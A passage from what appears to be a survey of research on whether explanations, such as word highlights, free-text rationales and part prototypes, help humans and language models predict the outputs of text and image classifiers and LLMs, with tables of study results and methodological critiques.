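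- LIME gives five words or facts, each with an estimated weight.
- Anchor gives a rule, which is a set of words or facts that almost always leads to the same prediction when present.
- Prototype gives the most similar training example and up to six features that made it similar.
- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the prediction changes.
- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The new inputs had no explanations, so explanations couldn't give away the answers. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the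 input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

The classifiers were wrong on half of the inputs in the forward test, so a participant who always named the true label would score 50%. Half of the edits in the counterfactual test changed the prediction. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers. The table gives the simulatability gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

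| | Film reviews, both tests | Income data, both tests | Forward test, both datasets | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
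| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the intervals for LIME on the income data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) exclude zero. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so neither gain is well established. But the intervals are wide. LIME's gain on film reviews could be anywhere between −8.6 and 10.6 points, so the study doesn't rule out that words helped a good deal.

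One item from the counterfactual test shows how a word-based explanation can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule covers only texts that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help people predict the new rating. LIME gave five words, but all had tiny weights. Only 7 of the 13 predictions people made with explanations were right. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish features that are sufficient for a prediction from those that are necessary for it.

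Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict who would get the edited version right. A rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and 5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for the income data. A small relationship is possible, but the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. Composite was among the best-rated methods on both datasets but had no clear effect on accuracy in either.

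### Editing the input and watching the model respond

Some of the students told Hase and Bansal they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues gave people much more contact with the model. Their classifiers sorted hotel reviews into genuine ones and fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Humans classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly. A linear model got 87.8% right, and BERT, a language model from 2018, got 89.8%.

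For each of 20 practice reviews, a participant guessed the model's output and then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident. The edits had to preserve the guest's experience, so "My husband and I" could become "We", but participants could not make up a complaint about rude staff. The prediction, the confidence and the highlights updated as the participant typed. A test review without highlights followed every two practice reviews. The average participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. Control groups did the same tasks without any highlights.

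| Model | Highlights during practice | Correct predictions of the model | Fall in confidence, test reviews (points) | Outputs changed, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | The model's own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
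| BERT | Weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | The same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

(Integrated gradients is a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from an empty reference input to the real one.)

No type of highlight significantly improved people's predictions. This is harder to explain for the linear model. That model is little more than a list of word weights, so its highlights were faithful and people could immediately test any idea about them. The estimated gain was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 6.7, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. Participants did pay attention to the highlights, since about half of their first deletions and replacements were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words.

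Participants did better at editing. During practice, with the linear model's weights in view, they changed 36.7% of its outputs, compared with 8.2% for the control group. Much of this advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed. On the test reviews, the remaining difference in confidence was about 3 points. Arora and colleagues call it significant at the 5% level, although their regression gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

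For BERT, the most useful aid was a list of words that applied to the model as a whole. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT's predictions and showed participants the linear model's 20 strongest words for each class, along with highlights based on its weights. This group changed 31.6% of BERT's outputs on the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the control group, but was no better at predicting BERT's outputs.

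People can learn to change a model's output without learning to predict it. Suppose a linear model adds up word weights and outputs "fake" when the total is above zero. "Chicago" has a weight of 0.8, "my" has 0.5, and several plainer words have −0.2 each. A review with "Chicago", "my" and four plain words has a total of $1.3-0.8=0.5$, so the output is "fake". Deleting "Chicago" lowers the total to −0.3 and changes the output to "genuine". But a review with the same two words and eight plain ones has a total of $1.3-1.6=-0.3$, so the output is already "genuine". Someone who has learned only about "Chicago" and "my" can edit the first review successfully but will mispredict the second. Arora and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people learn a few associations without understanding how they combine.

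### Highlights with and without the predicted label

Two studies used the same hotel reviews to measure decision accuracy. Participants judged whether each review was genuine or fake, with varying amounts of help from a model. As always with decision accuracy, part of any gain may come from participants copying the model.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested highlights and labels separately and together, with 80 people in each group. The linear model was right on 87% of the reviews. People without help were right on 51.1%, no better than guessing. Highlights alone, in shades of a single colour, raised this slightly. The predicted label alone raised it to 61.9%, and the label with highlights raised it to 72.5%. Showing the label with a statement that the model was about 87% accurate had a similar effect, raising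 it to 74.6%.

The extra 10.6 points from adding highlights to the label look like a gain in understanding, but people may simply have followed the model more often. With the label and highlights, participants agreed with the model on 78.7% of the reviews. Someone who did so on a random 78.7%, without regard to whether the model was right, would score

$$0.787\times 0.87+0.213\times 0.13\approx 0.71$$

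That is only about a point below what the participants achieved. Lai and Tan also tried highlighting random words. People then followed the model on 73.4% of the reviews, more often than when they saw only the label. The real highlights had a larger effect, so it mattered somewhat which words were highlighted. But people who saw the real highlights did not follow correct predictions significantly more often than incorrect ones.

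Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, gave participants a short tutorial with written guidelines and ten explained examples. Participants then judged whether 20 reviews were fake or genuine, and those without further help were right on about 60%. Highlighting words in one colour made no significant difference. Using two colours, red for words the model associated with fake reviews and green for words it associated with genuine ones, raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the model's predicted label did not significantly improve accuracy further.

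Lai and colleagues take this as a reason to show coloured highlights without the label, which leaves more of the decision to the person. However, the colours nearly reveal the label. One review in the study had seven red words and three green ones, and a participant could get the model's output, "fake", by counting them.

The tutorials alone are better evidence of learning, because participants had nothing to copy afterwards. In a separate experiment with 480 people, accuracy reached about 60% after each of five types of tutorial, though only two types were significantly better than no tutorial. People also did better with words from the linear model than with words from BERT, with or without a tutorial, even though BERT was right more often (90.9% against 86.3%).

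### When a correct highlight puzzles people

Lai and colleagues also asked 16 graduate students to think aloud while they worked. All 12 who saw examples with explanations were confused about why particular words pointed to genuine or fake reviews. For example, "Chicago" suggests a fake because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places. Highlighting the word is correct but doesn't explain this, and some students made up reasons to help them remember the words.

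Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words whose link to sentiment isn't obvious, using classifiers of Amazon product reviews. "Problems" sounds negative, but it predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The classifiers used single words and discarded very common ones, so they would have received little of those phrases except "problems". "Fit" predicts a negative review of car accessories because customers seldom mention fit unless the product didn't fit.

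The researchers gave 300 people four such words each and asked whether each word predicted positive or negative reviews. Without help, participants were right half the time, no better than guessing. Other groups received one or two of three aids: a pie chart of the positive and negative training reviews that contained the word, a sample of those reviews, or short typical phrases from them.

The pie chart made people's answers about sentiment more accurate, which is unsurprising because it shows the answer, but it didn't make them significantly better at describing realistic situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way. The phrases improved both. Full reviews helped people describe situations but didn't significantly improve their answers about sentiment, even though people spent longer on them. Phrases and the pie chart together improved every measure of understanding, including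 whether participants accepted that an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone can persuade people to accept an association without understanding it.

This experiment tested knowledge of one word at a time. Participants in Arora and colleagues' study also had some of this knowledge, but it wasn't enough to predict the model's output for a whole review.

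### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of highlights in large language models often measure something other than how well people predict the model's output. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users group words into phrases, then computes how much each group influenced the output. Four experts compared users' explanations with those from two automatic methods and preferred the users' versions in 64% of cases. A preference among four people doesn't show that phrases helped anyone predict what the model would do.

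*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a prediction test for text classifiers explained by themes instead of single words. Participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news items themselves, then received an explanation for each text and predicted the model's output. But the models were right on 80 to 90% of the chosen texts, so anyone who knew the true answers could predict most outputs without the explanations. The explanations also included how much each theme counted towards each class, which can reveal the output. Hase and Bansal had designed their tests to avoid both problems.

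*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used a stricter procedure, with 20 practice trials followed by 20 test trials. However, its highlights marked stretches of a line chart, and its AI was simulated.

The most direct recent comparison of words with longer stretches of text uses a language model in place of human participants. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small open models from 2024 answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The researchers produced the explanations by removing parts of the passage and measuring which ones influenced the answer most.

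| Explanation given to GPT-5-mini | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence from the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The evidence rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |

GPT-5-mini had the whole passage in every condition, so the copied sentence added only the information that the model had relied on it. Adding the key words to the sentence made the gain smaller. Of these types of explanation, whole sentences also helped a second predictor, DeepSeek-R1, the most. People might respond differently because a highlighted word can draw their eye to the sentence around it, while GPT-5-mini received the word in a separate statement.

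The near-zero result for words fits the older experiments with people, and Sun describes a limitation that could contribute to it. When a model checks a claim against evidence, the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Highlighting them separately doesn't show that the "Rodney" in the claim matches the "Rodney" in the evidence, although the prediction may rest on that match. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or spans of text instead of single words.

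## Do explanations in sentences help people predict what a model will do?

A sentence can express things that highlighted words can't, such as how two words are related or a rule that also covers other inputs. Most experiments on free-text explanations therefore test whether a reader can apply the explanation of one answer to a new question. Language models given such explanations usually predict other models' answers better. Few experiments have given people the same task, and the results are much weaker.

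### Eagles and penguins

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who relies on this explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about how the model behaves, even though both answers are correct. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a test of counterfactual simulatability for free-text explanations.

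In the test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then write several related questions, and human annotators judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each. The annotators have to follow the explanation wherever it applies and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, so they should infer "yes" for penguins. Questions for which the explanation implies no answer drop out. The remaining set, $C^*$, gives two scores:

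$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbb{1}[h(x')=o_{x'}]\qquad \text{generality}=1-\text{average similarity of two questions in }C^*$$

Here $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. Suppose the related questions ask whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats can fly. The rule about birds doesn't cover bats, so three questions remain, and the reader expects "yes" to all of them. If the model answers "yes" only for sparrows, the precision is 1/3.

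Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. One of the paper's similarity measures divides the number of content words two questions share by the number of distinct content words across the two. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one word out of three, as do the other two pairs, so the average similarity is 1/3 and the generality is 2/3. A higher generality score means that the explanation covers more varied questions, but not that it leads to correct predictions of the answers. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the generality score and the score for correct predictions.

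They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks, and used the same models to write the related questions. In one task, the models answered yes/no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, which require several facts. In the other, the models predicted which of two replies to a post people would prefer. The table gives the precision when the model reasoned before answering and when it explained its answer afterwards.

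| Explained model | Yes/no, reasoning first | Yes/no, explanation after | Preferred reply, reasoning first | Preferred reply, explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

People inferred the answers to the yes/no questions, and GPT-4 replaced them on the other task. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so random guesses would match the model half the time. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. It then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

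Whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after its answer made no clear difference, although only text written before the answer can influence it. There is also no comparison with predictions made without explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts could probably have predicted many of the answers to the related questions without an explanation.

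The paper's most important result is that an explanation's plausibility was almost uncorrelated with its precision. People rated the plausibility of four explanations per question, one from each model in each order, and the correlation with precision was only 0.012, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Noisy ratings don't account for this, because the correlation between different people's ratings was 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict. Both models are now several generations old, but the argument doesn't depend on how capable they were.

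### When the sentence gives the answer away

An explanation can also make a model look predictable just by revealing its output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. An explanation can leak the answer without repeating it word for word. One question in their data asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". Given the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", someone could pick "exhaustion" without reading the question.

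Explanations usually leak the answer. Hase and colleagues trained T5, the language model behind WT5, to guess the answer from the explanation alone. It succeeded for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E, the set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. They don't consider this a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. They wanted to know whether an explanation adds anything else.

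To compute their score, they first sort explanations into those that leak and those that don't. Within each group, they take the accuracy of predictions made from the input and explanation, minus the accuracy of predictions made from the input alone. The final score is the unweighted average of the two differences, regardless of group size.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 70% to 50%. The overall gain is $0.9\times 30-0.1\times 20=25$ points, but the leakage-adjusted score is only $(30-20)/2=5$ points because it gives the two groups equal weight.

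The table compares explanations from people and from three T5-based designs, with another T5 model as the reader.

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI: accuracy with explanation | e-SNLI: adjusted score | CoS-E: accuracy with explanation | CoS-E: adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model explains every option, then chooses | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |
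| Model explains its chosen label | 100.0% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model explains without using its label | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The last row shows why the adjustment matters. On e-SNLI the reader was right 93.7% of the time, but the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead it.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. The adjusted score had no clear relationship to the ratings. As in the study of plausibility, people's ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped with prediction.

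Asking readers to predict the model's answer to a changed input removes most of this problem, because the explanation was written for a different question. The explanation can still favour one answer if readers assume that the model will give the same answer again, so the experiment also needs a comparison in which readers see the original answer without the explanation.

### Simulatability gain and its normalised form

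That comparison gives the simulatability gain, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. The largest possible gain depends on the starting point. A reader who is right 60% of the time can improve by 40 points, but one who is right 90% of the time can improve by only 10. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

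$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

In their results, readers predicted Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour correctly 74.0% of the time without its explanations and 81.4% with them. This is a gain of 7.4 points out of a possible 26.0, or a normalised gain of about 28%. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, accuracy also rose by 7.4 points, from 69.3% to 76.7%, but the possible gain was 30.7 points, so the normalised gain was 24%.

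A normalised gain of 1 means that the explanations made all of the readers' predictions correct, and a negative value means that they made those predictions worse overall. The measure becomes unstable when readers already do very well without explanations. For example, going from 98% to 99% accuracy is a normalised gain of 0.5, but a few lucky guesses could produce it.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

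Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and self-driving car dilemmas, and turned the records into short descriptions. Each model made a prediction, such as whether an employee was likely to leave soon, explained it and listed the most important factors. The researchers then paired each case with a similar one, making 7,000 pairs in total. In six of the datasets, both cases were existing records that differed in at most two features.

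The readers were five language models. Four of them, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the 18 models being explained. Each reader was given the first case, the explained model's answer to it and the second case, and predicted the model's answer to the second case with and without the explanation. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points (11% to 37% when normalised).

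The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30%, so readers would have done better without them.

Readers gained more from the explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users, which averaged 135 words, than from the models' private reasoning, which averaged 722. Mayne and colleagues suggest that this is because useful information is harder to find in the longer text, and because the models were told to name the important factors in their explanations but not in their reasoning.

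No people took part in these tests. One reason not to assume that people would gain as much is that models that predicted more accurately without explanations gained less from them. Qwen3-32B was right 65.0% of the time without explanations and gained 11.9 points, while Gemini 3 Flash started at 79.4% and gained 4.8. Gemini had less room to improve, but its gain was also smaller as a share of the possible improvement, at about 23% compared with 34% for Qwen.

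The explanations also partly corrected the readers' habit of predicting a change in the model's answer when there was none. When the explained model gave the same answer to both cases, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. All five readers had this habit to some degree. A person who assumes that a model will usually answer similar questions alike would have less to correct.

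### Explanations from a different model

An explanation could help people predict a model's answers even if it doesn't describe the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible account of why an employee might leave could help a reader guess what a sensible model would answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

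| Family of the explained model | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation led to better predictions of its answers than another model's explanation did, and the confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, and Sonnet stressed her low salary for someone with a degree. For a second employee, who had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five readers predicted both models' answers correctly from the models' own explanations and incorrectly when the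 researchers swapped the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models know some things about themselves that an outside observer doesn't. But explanations from a different model that gave the same answer produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply.

The researchers also counted "highly misleading" explanations, where all five readers predicted wrongly. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between about 6% and 9% for the proprietary models they list. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue ahead and kill the men inside it, explaining that staying on course is preferable to swerving. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

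The name "highly misleading" is slightly too strong, because the count can include cases where readers would also have been wrong without the explanation. Some of the errors also occur because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

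### Summaries, advice and real conversations

All these tests use questions with a few fixed answers. Predictions of longer text are harder to score, because many different summaries of an article can follow the same rule. Chen and colleagues suggested asking readers to pick out the model's real output from among fakes.

Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped readers predict the summaries, but there was much room for improvement with the medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. An explanation can describe how a model chooses what to include in a summary, but it can hardly list everything the model would recommend for other medical complaints.

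In most tests, researchers also choose the questions in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for odd behaviour in models' responses to prompts from real conversations. Its automated system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

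In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The explanation that the names had misled the model therefore correctly predicts this drop.

The researchers used such cases to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Two produce descriptions or answers in ordinary language, and the third lists active features with a short description of each. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone.

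The outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Knowing what a model represents is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. The researchers caution that the tools may be more useful for sophisticated behaviour, and that many of their real uses involve questions with no checkable answer.

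Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. It worked better to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt.

However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well, so this experiment gave no evidence of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. Both results can be true, because Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from models without special training, while this experiment tested yes/no predictions after training. All the readers in both studies were language models.

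### Tests with people

Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?*, studied a model that answered questions about pictures. The explanations didn't help people predict its answers or its failures. People did get better at predicting both when they practiced and saw the model's answers, without any explanation. This suggests testing whether an explanation teaches people more than the same time spent watching the model, which is a demanding comparison.

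Hase and colleagues found a more favourable result. To check their automatic score, three of the researchers tried to predict a model's output themselves on 600 examples, with explanations from people and from one of the models. The explanations corrected 105 wrong predictions and made 57 right ones wrong, a net gain of 8 percentage points. But these readers were experts in the subject, and they judged that about 71% of the explanations gave away the answer. The researchers had also deliberately balanced the sample between leaking and non-leaking explanations, so the gain doesn't show how much ordinary users would benefit.

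Hong and Roth (2026) ran the most direct test with explanations like those in use today, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers were students, and most used language models often. They saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation in view. The study used seven kinds of follow-up, with 100 questions for each.

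| Follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Condition reversed | 36% | 40% | 4 |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 4 |
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% | 2 |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2.0 |

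The normalised gain is $2.0/38.6$, or about 5%. To get a rough standard error, we can treat the 700 predictions in each condition as independent:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.614\times 0.386+0.634\times 0.366}{700}}\approx 0.026$$

The gain is therefore 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 and a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 7 points. The true standard error could be smaller, because people answered the same questions with and without explanations. But the net improvement was only 14 or 15 of the 700 predictions, which would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 50 to 60 predictions had switched between right and wrong. Repeated answers from the same 28 people add uncertainty. Some of the improvement could also come from a second look, because no group answered the questions twice without explanations.

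Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict what the model will do, but they call the improvement modest and uneven and acknowledge that their sample was small. Their figures are compatible with a small benefit or none. The average confidence rating changed much more, rising from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Language models that did the same task appeared to benefit far more. The average gain was about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. On follow-up questions written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 56.6% of the time without GPT-4's reasoning and 91.4% of the time with it. Its overall accuracy rose by 33 points, from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose by only 4 points, from 84.3% to 88.2%.

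If it had also guessed on the remaining questions and got half of them right, the gain would have been about 16 points, which is half the published figure but still far more than the gain for people.

The language models were also poor substitutes for the participants, matching their predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but their annotators judged what an explanation logically implies, which depends less on personal guesses about how a model behaves.

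Participants' written reasons show that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant inferred from this how the model would answer a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other follow-ups were so close to the original question that people had already predicted the same answer, and the explanation could not help.

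Explanations also failed when the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation didn't address. One participant read that something would be possible "if all conditions align", but couldn't tell what the model would answer once a condition had changed. Finally, some explanations included a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one participant expected the model to rate police work as dangerous. In such cases, people sometimes changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

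## Do object parts help people follow an image classifier?

Classifiers such as ProtoPNet base their predictions on matched parts, but people see only pairs of image patches and have to work out what the patches have in common. In experiments, people found many of the parts recognisable but seldom agreed that the matched regions looked alike. They could usually work out the classifier's answer when they saw the scores, but they found it much harder to choose the right answer from the pictures alone.

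### Choosing between four explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, or 950 people in all. Two use heatmaps. GradCAM colours the regions that contributed most to a trained classifier's prediction, while BagNet is a classifier that scores small regions for each class and adds up the scores. The other two use part prototypes. ProtoPNet matches parts as in the grebe example, and ProtoTree checks a photograph for one prototype at a time, and each result determines which branch of a tree to follow next.

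The researchers had to simplify both part-based methods. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights, so the researchers showed only each prototype and the part of the image it matched. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

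In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and chose the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names because participants who recognised the object could have answered from the name alone. Without names or explanations, a control group would have had no basis for answering, so the results are compared with random guessing. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

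| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class chosen, model right | Correct class chosen, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants overrelied on the models, accepting about 60% of wrong predictions on average. They were best at telling right from wrong predictions with ProtoPNet, where they accepted right ones about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the difference was only 3 points. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with such trees probably wasn't the reason.

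Participants' accuracy in the distinction task was about 40% overall, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM, their accuracy was well above 40% when the model was right, but no better than chance when it was wrong. With the two heatmap methods, participants also had to name the class the model had predicted. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to compare colours, but they answered correctly just 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

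*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* raises several objections to this design. The study covered only two part-prototype methods, on one dataset, and scored participants against the true bird species, which most people don't know. It also used ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the network responded to the background. Finally, it hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, although ProtoPNet uses the scores of all its prototypes together.

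The objection about hidden scores is important because participants lacked information that the model used. But showing the scores lets people find the answer without looking at the parts.

### Three conditions for a part explanation

A wrong choice in the distinction task doesn't reveal where the reader went astray. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* therefore separates three conditions that a part explanation has to meet:

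- The part is recognisable. A person can see that the grebe prototype shows a folded wing.
- The match looks right. The person agrees that the region marked in the new photograph shows the same thing.
- The combination leads to the answer. The person can see how the wing and the other matched parts add up to "grebe".

The researchers tested each condition separately, with crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. They trained six part-prototype methods on photographs of birds, cars, and a small set of dogs, cats and related animals. They also included ACE, which finds recurring image segments but doesn't classify anything. They outlined the area where the network's response was strongest instead of using rectangles.

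| Method | Part acceptable | Match acceptable | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

### Recognising the part

For the first column, participants saw two patches from different methods and could accept one, both or neither. In an earlier version they had to choose one, and the ranking was nearly the same, with TesNet first (chosen in 73% of its comparisons), ProtoTree second (64%) and ProtoPNet third (52%).

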